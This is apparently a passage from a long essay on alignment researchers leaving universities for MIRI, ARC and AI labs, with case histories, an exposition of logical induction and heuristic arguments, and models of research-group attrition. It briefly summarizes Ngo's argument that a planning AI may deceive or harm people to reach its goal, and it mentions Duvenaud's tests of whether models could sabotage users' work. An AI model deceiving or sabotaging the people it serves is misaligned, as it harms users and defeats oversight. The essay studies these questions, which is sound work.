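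In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, he later judged most of that work "basically useless". He had also given up hope that academic machine learning theory would help in time. He had found its mathematical guarantees too loose to be very informative about real systems, and had learned far more from experiments. He still thought machine learning researchers undervalued conceptual work, but he now preferred quick experiments and rough proof sketches to hard theorems. He had once been unsure whether academia was a good place for him to do research, and was now "pretty confident it's not".

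Chan left his doctoral program gradually. He worked at Redwood Research on interpretability and on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. In January 2023 he joined METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. His MATS profile listed both his METR job and his ongoing PhD, and the nonprofit FAR.AI listed him in *Lawrence Chan* as a fifth-year doctoral candidate and a member of its board. METR's *Lawrence Chan* later referred to the doctorate in the past tense and did not mention a degree. Someone counting alignment researchers in 2023 could have classified him as working inside a university, outside one, or both.

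He later continued to do some mathematical theory outside Berkeley, but on different questions. Between two periods at METR, he worked on *Compact Proofs*, a project that aims to use an understanding of how a model works internally to prove guarantees about its performance. His account on the forum LessWrong, LawrenceC, now lists his employer as Cal OES, California's emergency services office.

### Two philosophers

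Richard Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, then worked as an engineer on DeepMind's safety team. He returned to Cambridge for a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence. Wiblin recounts in a later interview that Ngo left the PhD in 2021 after a year to take a job in AI governance at OpenAI.

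Ngo explained his moves as a search for the biggest gaps in the field. He first thought they were technical, then found the alignment problem much less clearly defined than he had expected, and later saw gaps in governance. A doctorate on one question is a poor fit for someone who keeps changing subjects to work on the biggest gaps.

His best-known work is conceptual. The report *AGI Safety from First Principles* tries to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous without relying on the field's inherited assumptions. He summarized the argument in the interview. AI systems are becoming able to do tasks they were not trained on, and they will most likely do this by modeling the world and reasoning about which actions lead to which outcomes. A system that mostly imitates its training data will stay roughly within familiar bounds, but one that invents its own plans may deceive or harm people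 in pursuing its goal, so that goal has to be very close to what people want. Each step is open to dispute, and Ngo was unsure whether the AI systems that play complex video games plan or have just learned many rules of thumb.

Ngo continued this work at OpenAI in the time left over from governance, and in 2022 he released the paper *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. He had also designed a course, AGI Safety Fundamentals (Filan 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). A course can bring many more newcomers into the field than one doctoral supervisor can, but it cannot give each of them years of criticism. When Ngo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he planned to do mostly independent research on governance and alignment, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

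Daniel Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD program for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. According to doc.surf's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of a Wikipedia biography, he was pursuing the doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he had earned a master's in 2017 and held a fellowship in 2018–2019. He later moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, then joined OpenAI's governance staff in 2022.

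On his own profile, Kokotajlo does not explain why he left his PhD, but he says he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AI with human-level general abilities. He resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of his equity at stake, according to TIME. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and is known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of the arrival of superintelligence written as a story.

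### Students who finished and left anyway

Adam Gleave recommends a doctorate to people who want to lead research, and he completed one himself. According to his Foresight Institute biography, he earned his PhD at Berkeley under Russell and spent time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He then co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tries to start and speed up new lines of alignment research, and became its chief executive. He and Chan shared a university, a supervisor and later an organisation, but only Gleave's biography mentions a doctorate.

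Mrinank Sharma completed a PhD in machine learning at Oxford and joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He led the team that researches ways to prevent misuse of the company's models, and left on 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, which VKTR printed in full, he recalled arriving in San Francisco after his PhD, wanting to contribute to AI safety. He wrote that he was glad to have studied sycophancy and its causes, among other work.

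Anthropic has also hired PhD graduates from more distant fields. Trenton Bricken earned a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard and now works on having Claude audit AI systems for misalignment, according to The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken*. In machine learning generally, people commonly join companies after finishing a PhD. The first ten doctoral graduates listed among former members in Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* all joined or founded companies. The one person near the top of the list who became an assistant professor had been a postdoctoral researcher in the lab.

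Gleave could apply for a faculty post now, while Burns and Ngo would probably have to finish a degree first. But a graduate who never applies for one adds no more to the supply of supervisors than a student who drops out.

### Which departures cost universities a theorist

Most of the students who left without finishing had not been doing alignment theory, so universities lost no existing theorist when they went.

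| Student | Doctorate | How it ended | Working on alignment theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler | Machine learning, Stanford | Leave after two weeks, then left | No |
| Olsson | Computational neuroscience, NYU | Left after three years with a master's | No |
| Burns | Machine learning, Berkeley | Left for OpenAI by 2023 | A little; mostly experiments |
| Chan | AI, Berkeley | Moved to nonprofits while still enrolled | Yes at first, then experiments |
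| Ngo | Philosophy of machine learning, Cambridge | Left in 2021 after one year | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Philosophy, North Carolina | Left for AI Impacts | Unclear |

Ziegler and Olsson are better described as gains to alignment research as a whole. Neither had published on alignment, and both began working on machine learning safety because a company hired them. Ziegler might have become a theorist at Stanford, given his background in mathematical proof, but he said he had no question he was burning to answer.

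Ngo is the clearest loss. He was doing conceptual work on alignment in a philosophy program that could have examined it closely, and he left with most of the thesis still to write. He kept publishing on the subject, but Cambridge lost a thesis on AI and evolution and a possible future supervisor. Chan's change of mind about theory may have mattered more than his change of employer, since he would probably have done experiments even if he had stayed at Berkeley full-time.

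Ngo and Chan's departures represent a small expected loss of future supervisors. If each had the 12.4% chance of becoming a professor that Roy and colleagues estimated for engineering graduates, the expected loss is about a quarter of a professor. That chance is surely too low for two unusually capable students, but even at 50% each, the expected loss is one supervisor. In a field with only 20 supervisors, as in the earlier illustration, that is 5% of the total.

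Chan has pointed to another drawback, this one for newcomers to the field. Looking back in late 2024, he wrote that a growing number of people wanted to enter AI safety while more mentors had gone back to doing research themselves. With fewer people free to assess newcomers, the field relied more on rules of thumb. He thought its culture had also shifted towards experiments, partly because Anthropic had become the central place for safety researchers and junior applicants there had to show quick results in machine learning. If he is right, companies affect alignment theory even when they hire no theorists, because students who want to work at one have a reason to choose experiments from the start.

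### What these accounts leave out

People whose move succeeded are much more likely to describe it than people whose move failed. At the start of the 2018 interview, Wiblin asked listeners whose careers 80,000 Hours had changed to write in, because its donors needed to see such changes. The request was reasonable, but it collects stories from people who moved. Ziegler's account has no counterpart from someone who left a PhD, read papers for six weeks and then failed the interview.

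Public case histories can overstate how often leaving works out if people who do well are more likely to tell their stories. Suppose 100 students leave for alignment jobs and 20 do well. If half of those 20 tell their stories in public, and one in twenty of the other 80 does, readers will find ten happy accounts and four unhappy ones. Judging by these accounts alone, they would put the success rate at 71% when it is 20%.

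Students who are content to stay in a PhD have less reason to explain themselves, because they have no decision to announce. Erik Jenner, a doctoral student in AI safety, did write about his first year and a half in *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, and Chan borrowed the format for his own post. Jenner wrote about his opinions on AI, which he thought had changed mainly through research experience, reading and conversations in Berkeley.

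People give their reasons for leaving afterwards, and those reasons change. Olsson left because she was unhappy and worked out her explanation later. Ziegler took leave after three problems came up at once, none of which appears in the summary at the top of the episode. Chan left METR in 2023 to work on interpretability and returned in August 2024. If he had written about the decision only in 2023, he would have made a confident case for leaving. He now thinks that leaving made sense given what he knew at the time but was a mistake in hindsight, because he had undervalued what he could do at METR.

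Some writers also hold things back. Chan removed a passage about the leading AI companies from his post, and told a reader who asked why that he did not want to risk annoying METR without checking with its communications staff. Kokotajlo could speak freely about OpenAI because he had refused to sign its non-disparagement clause, which would have kept any colleague who signed it from criticising the company in the same way. Even a full, public letter can be read in more than one way. Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and also that he had seen how hard it was for himself, the company and society to let values govern actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took this as a sign that the company had drifted from its founding principles.

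The accounts are also not independent of one another. A reader told Chan that his changes of view could almost summarize how the average person in the San Francisco Bay Area who worries about AI had changed their mind over the previous five to ten years, and Chan agreed that this was broadly right. Ten people from that circle who gave the same reason for leaving a university would provide much less evidence than ten who had arrived at it independently.

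## Case histories: theorists who left universities for MIRI and the Alignment Research Center

MIRI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hired people specifically to do alignment theory, so their recruits are a more direct test of whether universities lost theorists than the students who joined OpenAI are.

MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014. Much of it concerned reasoners that are part of the world they think about, are smaller than that world, and must also reason about themselves. Ordinary decision theory assumes away all three difficulties. MIRI wanted mathematicians for this work and hired several over the next three years.

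### MIRI's recruits

MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) introduced most of the new team. Two years later, MIRI (2017) announced two more researchers, both from Google.

| Researcher | Education | Earlier job | Start at MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | Maths PhD, Berkeley | Machine learning and data science at Quixey | March 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | Master's in computer science, Stanford | None listed | August 2015 |
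| Andrew Critch | Maths PhD, Berkeley | Algorithmic trading at Jane Street | September 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | Maths PhD at UCLA, still in progress when MIRI hired him | None listed | Planned for late 2015 |
| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics, Waterloo | Deep learning at Google | April 2017 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Bachelor's in maths, Stanford | Software engineering at Google | April 2017 |

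None of the six is known to have abandoned a doctorate to join MIRI. LaVictoire and Critch had finished their doctorates and worked in industry before joining. Garrabrant was the only one MIRI recruited straight from a doctoral program, and it expected him to finish the degree before he started.

Their degrees were also in subjects other than alignment. Critch had applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models, and Garrabrant was working on enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. If those two and LaVictoire each had the 12.4% chance of a professorship that Roy and colleagues estimated for engineering graduates, universities lost an expected 0.37 professors. Most such professors would have stayed with their original subject. If one in five had taken up alignment, the expected loss was less than a tenth of an alignment supervisor. Mathematics departments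 hire differently from engineering departments, but no plausible correction for this makes the figure large.

MIRI also did some of the training itself. Garrabrant had attended its Summer Fellows Program and was posting new results on its research forum before he was hired. Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months. Herreshoff had gone to its first research workshop, along with Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. These researchers learned the subject from workshops and collaborators when hardly any university department could have taught it.

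### Logical induction

The team's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. For example, a computer can work out the 87,653rd digit of π without observing the world, but a person who has not done the calculation is still unsure whether that digit is a 7.

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the theory, a conclusion must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

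*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 70% likely. The reasoner can revise every price once a day, and must buy or sell at the prices it sets.

Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The reasoner's task is to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

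Traders try to profit from its mistakes. A trader is a computer program that takes the current and past prices each day and computes what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Each day, the trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of calling statements true or false that is consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

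For example, suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and never learns. A trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10.

| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest possible value of shares | Lowest possible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | $100 | +$50 |
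| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | +$500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its profit grows without limit, so this reasoner fails the criterion. The reasoner could instead halve the gap between its price and $1 each day from day 11, charging 75 cents, then 87.5 cents, and so on. The trader's later gains would then be 25 cents, 12.5 cents, and so on, adding up to no more than 50 cents. Its profit couldn't exceed $5.50, so this particular trader would no longer exploit the market.

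Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, without showing which. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and the twenty shares must be worth at least $10. To stop a trader from repeating this, the reasoner must set prices that add up to about $1 or more. To meet the criterion, its prices therefore have to reflect logical connections between statements as well as individual proofs.

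The scheme could have failed on self-referential statements, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the share pays $1 and buyers profit. Otherwise it is worthless and sellers profit. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem by requiring a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

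The same trick helps prove the main theorem, that an algorithm satisfying the criterion exists for any theorem prover. Roughly, the algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day searches for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

Garrabrant and colleagues had listed properties that earlier writers wanted from a good reasoner. They designed the criterion to ensure that a computer could run the method and that efficient traders could not exploit it, then proved that ten other properties on the list followed. One is that prices eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could gain 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. Another is that the reasoner learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner comes to expect this of the program's later outputs long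 before anyone could run it to check. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and the theorems give no useful limit on how long it takes to learn. It also has no way of deciding which statements are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

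### Would a university have paid for it?

One defence of the nonprofits is that they paid for theory no university department would have supported. Logical induction is a good test of that claim, because its five authors all worked at MIRI and it had no obvious customers.

University researchers, including philosophers and computer scientists, had studied the question for more than sixty years. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking called for a weaker version of the betting arguments behind probability theory, and MIRI's team eventually supplied something close to it. Garrabrant and colleagues also drew on a 2013 argument by Scott Aaronson that computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem needs, must play a part in the answer. They cite earlier proposals too, including one from 2014 by Christiano.

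A university department would have been much less likely than MIRI to let five people work on *Logical Induction* together. The full paper runs to more than 120 pages with its appendices, which is awkwardly long for a field that publishes mainly in short conference papers. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) later gave a short version but had to leave out the proofs.

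Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, thought there was a more basic problem than length. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), he complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose main achievement was to make its authors less confused about something. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated, so they rarely impress reviewers. He also apologised for his own academic papers, which he thought poorly explained what had originally confused him.

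His complaint applies to AI conferences more than to universities as a whole. In 2020, the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a related paper by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on what it means to approximate an answer well with limited computing time. MIRI's funding probably let more people work on logical induction, and finish it sooner, than a department would have. It's less plausible that no department would ever have worked on it.

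### Private by default

In 2017 MIRI began a second program alongside agent foundations. Its researchers hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small corrections. They wanted it to be equally general, but with workings people could understand from the start. The work involved a lot of programming, and MIRI began to recruit engineers as well as mathematicians.

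The following year MIRI announced that it would keep most new results to itself unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. The reason outsiders found most striking was that publishing could be dangerous, because an idea that makes AI easier to align might also make it more powerful, and it is hard to tell in advance. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation and doesn't speed anything up, so its inventors could safely have shared it with everyone. Probability theory looked just as harmless, but it later helped people invent machine learning.

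He also gave two practical reasons. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose risks they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. Writing for outsiders took time that he thought MIRI should spend on research.

The reports from the retreats that researchers felt freer are weak evidence, because MIRI offered no comparison of their private and public work.

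Soares's historical analogy can also be used to argue against MIRI's policy. He likened MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood electricity and magnetism by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with observations. Practical scientists could skip those pages, he wrote, and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. But as Soares himself recounts, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, and under MIRI's policy a university researcher in Maxwell's position could not have read the notebooks.

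MIRI said openly that it expected more trouble attracting new researchers and judging their ability, getting useful criticism from visitors and academics, and showing donors that the work was worth funding. It also expected other researchers to lose the chance to build on its results. MIRI planned to work hard on the recruitment problem, was not much worried about slowing outsiders down, and expected to face the other problems in full.

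MIRI was giving up much of what working through universities provides. One commenter on Bensinger's (2018) *On MIRI's new research directions* thought that keeping work closed by default was very bad for building a field. MIRI had already accepted much of that objection, saying that building a field was no longer its aim, partly because so many other people concerned about AI were already doing it.

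### How the private work went

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

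Those three explanations call for different responses. Someone else should try again if the team made mistakes in carrying out the project, but not if the theory was wrong. Outsiders might have been able to tell which it was if they could have read the work. A doctoral thesis on a failed idea at least gives others something to read. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, since many organisations would have dropped the project quietly, but it didn't tell other researchers what had failed.

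Some of the staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments.

MIRI had continued to publish some of its work. In the same year, Garrabrant released Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework in which the line between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one describes the situation. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which models a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. Evan Hubinger, who later moved to Anthropic, compared eleven proposals for building safe AI and mentored two newcomers to the field. MIRI warned, however, that its public work was not representative of its research overall.

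A second criticism of the nonprofits is that they took theory away from students and reviewers. Whether this is true of MIRI depends on the period. Before 2017, it put its main results online, where anyone could check the proofs, and its workshops brought in people who had no professor training them in the subject. From 2017 to 2020, its largest effort went into work that no student or reviewer could see. But much of that effort came from engineers and MIRI's own senior staff, so the secrecy deprived universities of ideas more than of people.

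### The end of MIRI's technical program

MIRI (2024) dates the decline of its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, well before it publicly changed direction. It came to believe that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, was moving far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. This judgement was about the pace of the research and doesn't imply that anyone had found a flaw in the mathematics.

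According to *MIRI updates*, the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team. In the first half of the year, Demski had lost much research time to discussing the decision and then applying for grants and jobs. After more than a month without a job, Demski had no grant and was inviting readers to donate through Patreon.

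MIRI's theorists lacked the security of a permanent university post, and their employer depended heavily on one donor. In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI reported. MIRI ended the program because its leaders wanted to spend its money on something else, not because it was short of money. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years.

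MIRI spent a lot for such a small subject, between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or at least $27 million in all. If we assume, for illustration, that a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year for five years, $27 million would pay for 54 doctorates. This comparison makes universities look better than they should, because MIRI's total includes administration and, in 2020, the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, and because in 2019 there were too few professors of alignment theory to supervise 54 students. MIRI's donors also might not have given the money to a university. Still, even a tenth of it could have paid for about five new theorists to earn doctorates, which they would have kept after their funder lost interest.

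Even people sympathetic to MIRI disagree about what the money achieved. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, said the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk" when it was active and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. MIRI's leaders presumably thought well of the team too, but they did not think it would finish its work in time.

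### Paul Christiano's route to ARC

Christiano is the clearest case of someone who trained in one subject at a university and then used that training in alignment theory. As an undergraduate at MIT, he took a course with Aaronson, and his course project became a joint paper on quantum money, currency that quantum physics would make impossible to forge. He then did a PhD in quantum computing at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani, who had also been Aaronson's adviser. According to Aaronson, Christiano worked on AI safety part-time throughout, then left quantum computing to do it full-time.

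Berkeley supported some alignment theory without setting out to. Christiano had a supervisor in a neighbouring field, the tools of complexity theory, and enough freedom to spend time on a subject with few academic specialists. His case suggests that universities, and not only nonprofits, could support such work in the early 2010s.

Christiano helped start OpenAI's safety group. One of his main ideas there was iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving each part to an AI assistant. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the person and assistants working together, then use copies of it to answer harder questions, and repeat the process. If every step only imitates people, the result might be both capable and safe. Yudkowsky objected that the scheme hides the hard part of the problem in how the assistants interact.

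*What just happened?*, a critical history of those years by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the theory soon lost its connection to the engineering. The safety group put much of its effort into training language models from people's judgements of their answers, which also made the models more useful and led towards ChatGPT. In this account, a researcher who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same.

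The author writes with hindsight and is openly angry with the field, and Christiano has defended the work on human feedback and disputed its importance to ChatGPT. But the author's account of what happens to theory inside a company is plausible. OpenAI could test a training method on its models within weeks, but nobody could run an experiment to settle whether iterated amplification would remain safe in a system far more capable than humans. Christiano later left to found ARC, where theory did not have to compete with a product.

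When Christiano left quantum computing, universities lost a likely professor who was unusually well suited to supervising alignment theorists. When Aaronson went on leave to work at OpenAI, he wrote that students usually follow their professors, but that he was following his student. He credited Christiano with much of the interest in complexity theory that he found among safety researchers, who were keener on its relevance than he was. He also thought Christiano had laid the foundations for a substantial mathematical theory, though it was still at a "ridiculously primitive stage". A professor who reads a former student's work can bring its questions back to campus even if the student never returns.

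### Heuristic arguments

Much of ARC's theoretical work concerns heuristic arguments, which estimate how a system behaves when no proof is available. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way informally. They first assume that two things are unrelated, make an estimate, and correct it whenever they notice a connection.

Twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. The chance that a number near n is prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of n. If one number being prime did not affect the chance that the number two higher is prime, the chance that both are prime would be the square of that figure. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs below one million.

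But the two numbers are connected. Every prime above 2 is odd, and two more than an odd number is also odd, which doubles the second number's chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 cuts the estimate by a quarter, because a typical number has a one-in-three chance of being a multiple of 3, while two more than a large prime has a one-in-two chance. The table applies the corrections one at a time.

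| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | about 6,250 |
| Division by 2 | about 12,500 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | about 9,400 |
| Division by every prime | about 8,250 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within about 1% of the true value, and mathematicians can make the same kind of estimate for ranges far too large to count.

The same reasoning could be useful for AI safety because it might reveal failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does something harmful only when two internal conditions occur together, and each occurs on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the harm occurs once in 100 million inputs. But studying the model's workings might show that both conditions respond partly to the same feature of the input, so that the second occurs one time in ten when the first does. The estimate would then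 rise to one in 100,000. A test on 10,000 random inputs would still miss the problem about nine times in ten, but a chatbot that answered 100 million questions would cause the harm about 1,000 times.

Logical induction also gives estimates for claims that nobody has proved, but Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the way their algorithm revises its beliefs is not very transparent. Its estimates are prices set by a growing number of competing traders, and it is hard to explain why a particular price is 30 cents. A heuristic argument is easier to inspect because it consists of steps that someone else can read and dispute.

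It can also mislead, as the second line of the table shows. Someone who noticed the connection through division by 2 and stopped there would double the estimate and end up further from the truth than someone who had noticed nothing. An AI company that wanted a reassuring answer could exploit this by listing only the connections that make a failure look less likely. A correct proof, by contrast, stays correct whatever anyone notices later. A formal theory of heuristic arguments would need rules for combining partial arguments and for deciding when an estimate has taken enough into account.

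Until such rules exist, the best protection is a critic who knows about division by 3. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that ARC has roughly four full-time-equivalent researchers, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Most of the number theorists and complexity theorists who could spot a missing connection work in universities.

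## Case histories: professors who left or went on leave

Jacob Tsimerman is a number theorist at the University of Toronto. In July 2026, minutes after winning a Fields Medal, he announced that he would soon join OpenAI's safety division. He is on leave from Toronto, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026).

Tsimerman had no known alignment group, so no alignment student lost a supervisor when he left. His leave temporarily deprives Toronto's number theorists of a colleague but gives alignment research a mathematician it probably would not have had otherwise. In the remark Tiku quotes, he named the division but no project, so he may or may not work on theory. If he does, he is well qualified to find the kind of hidden connection between numbers that can ruin a heuristic argument. Outsiders could check the result only if OpenAI let him publish it.

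A university loses more when the professor already supervises alignment students, as Sam Bowman did.

### The alignment group at New York University

Bowman finished a PhD at Stanford in 2016 on early neural network models for text and became a professor of data science, linguistics and computer science at NYU. He writes on his site that he led NYU's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. He now works on technical AI safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU.

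The group mostly ran experiments, some of which tested ideas from alignment theory. One is that a person could supervise a more knowledgeable AI by listening to two AIs argue opposite sides of a question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael, Bowman and colleagues tested this with people in place of the AIs. Two debaters who had read a long passage argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who had not read the passage saw only their arguments and short quotations from the text. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

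That experiment didn't require a frontier lab's computers. Bowman was already studying the same general problem at Anthropic, which in November 2022 published his experiment on people who answered hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did better with its help than either they or the chatbot did alone. Bowman therefore kept working on the same alignment problem after he moved, but NYU lost him as a supervisor.

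Bowman led the group for about two years, and a doctorate takes about five. A student who started with him in 2022 would have needed another adviser, or remote supervision from Bowman, for more than half the degree. His site does not list where the group's students went. They still had other machine learning researchers around them, because Bowman belonged to two larger NYU research groups. But a colleague who can supervise work on language models may know little about alignment.

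Bowman is still officially an associate professor at NYU, so a count of alignment supervisors based on its staff list would include him, although his main work is at a company.

### A decision theorist at Illinois

In March 2026 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced in *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* that Ben Levinstein had been on leave at Anthropic and would leave the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign that autumn to continue there. Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at Illinois, works on epistemology (the theory of knowledge), the philosophy of AI and decision theory, and has written about decision theory with Nate Soares of MIRI.

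Readers of the blog were asked whether a tenured philosopher had ever left a university for an AI company before. They suggested two possible precedents, one who went to Apple and one who went to Meta.

Ngo and Kokotajlo left philosophy before they could supervise anyone. Levinstein had a permanent post and already worked on a subject close to agent foundations, so his move may be a bigger loss to alignment theory than either of theirs. Leiter Reports does not describe his job at Anthropic, but the loss would be smaller if he still works on decision theory there, or if his Illinois students were writing about something else.

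Illinois can also hire a successor, and the market for philosophers of AI is unusually active. Palmer (2026) reports in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* that there is "exploding demand" for professors who can study the questions AI raises about knowledge and humanity, even though the job market for humanities scholars may be bleaker than ever.

But the philosophy of AI is broad. Illinois could hire someone who studies whether chatbots understand language or could be conscious, and still have nobody new to supervise a thesis on how an ideal agent should make decisions.

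### What leave does to a research group

When a professor goes on leave, current students often keep the same supervisor, at least part-time, as Aaronson's students did. The students who would have arrived during the leave are easier to overlook.

Suppose a professor admits one doctoral student each autumn and every student takes five years to finish. The table shows the size of the group in three cases, each starting in 2026: the professor takes two years of leave and then returns, works half-time at a company and admits a student only every other year, or takes leave and never returns. In every case the professor continues to supervise current students, and nobody joins the group during a full leave.

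| Autumn | Two-year leave | Half-time from 2026 | Never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2027 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2028 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2029 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2030 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2031 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2032 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A two-year leave keeps the group below its full size for six autumns. Working half-time shrinks the group less at first, but by 2030 it leaves the group smaller than a two-year leave would. If the professor never returns, the group is gone by 2030, but no student loses a supervisor along the way, which helps explain why a university might be slow to notice.

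Gofman and Jin (2021) studied how the loss of AI professors affected the start-ups that students of their universities later founded. They found harm mainly when professors left before the students enrolled. Students already enrolled when a professor left had had some chance to learn from that professor.

The comparison with alignment theory is loose, because a doctoral student needs a professor to criticise their work for years, while a future founder may need only a course or two. A professor's departure halfway through a PhD could therefore do the student much more harm. If the department has no other alignment researcher, the student may have to change topic.

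When a professor goes on leave, the university normally holds the post for them and at most hires someone temporary to cover the teaching, whereas after a resignation it can hire a permanent replacement. Illinois went without Levinstein while he was on leave and could fill his post permanently only once he gave it up.

Some universities limit how long professors can be on leave. Stanford allows tenured professors two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, and longer for government jobs, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A professor who always used the full allowance would be away for 29% of their career. But professors in the private sector do have to decide after two years whether to return, which is better for students and colleagues than waiting five years to learn that someone isn't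 coming back.

### Do professors come back?

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, describes an ideal cycle in which professors go into industry, gain experience unavailable on campus, and return to teach it to their students. He doubts that this cycle will continue and expects most of his colleagues who have joined AI labs on leave to stay there, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If he had the labs' research resources, he said, he would find it very hard to give them up and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

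Levinstein's reported move fits his prediction, since it began as leave and was due to end in resignation. Bowman has also been on leave for a long time. But at least two professors who worked on alignment at companies did return.

Aaronson stayed at OpenAI for two years instead of the planned one, then returned to the University of Texas, where his time at the company led him to supervise alignment research. In 2025 he announced on his blog that Open Philanthropy had given him a large grant to build a group of students and postdocs in Austin to work on theoretical computer science motivated by alignment.

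David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor, took an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, where he worked on tests of whether the company's models could sabotage their users' work. Gonzalez's argument about equipment applies more to him than to Aaronson, who can do much of his work with a whiteboard. Duvenaud still returned to Toronto, giving up his access to the models.

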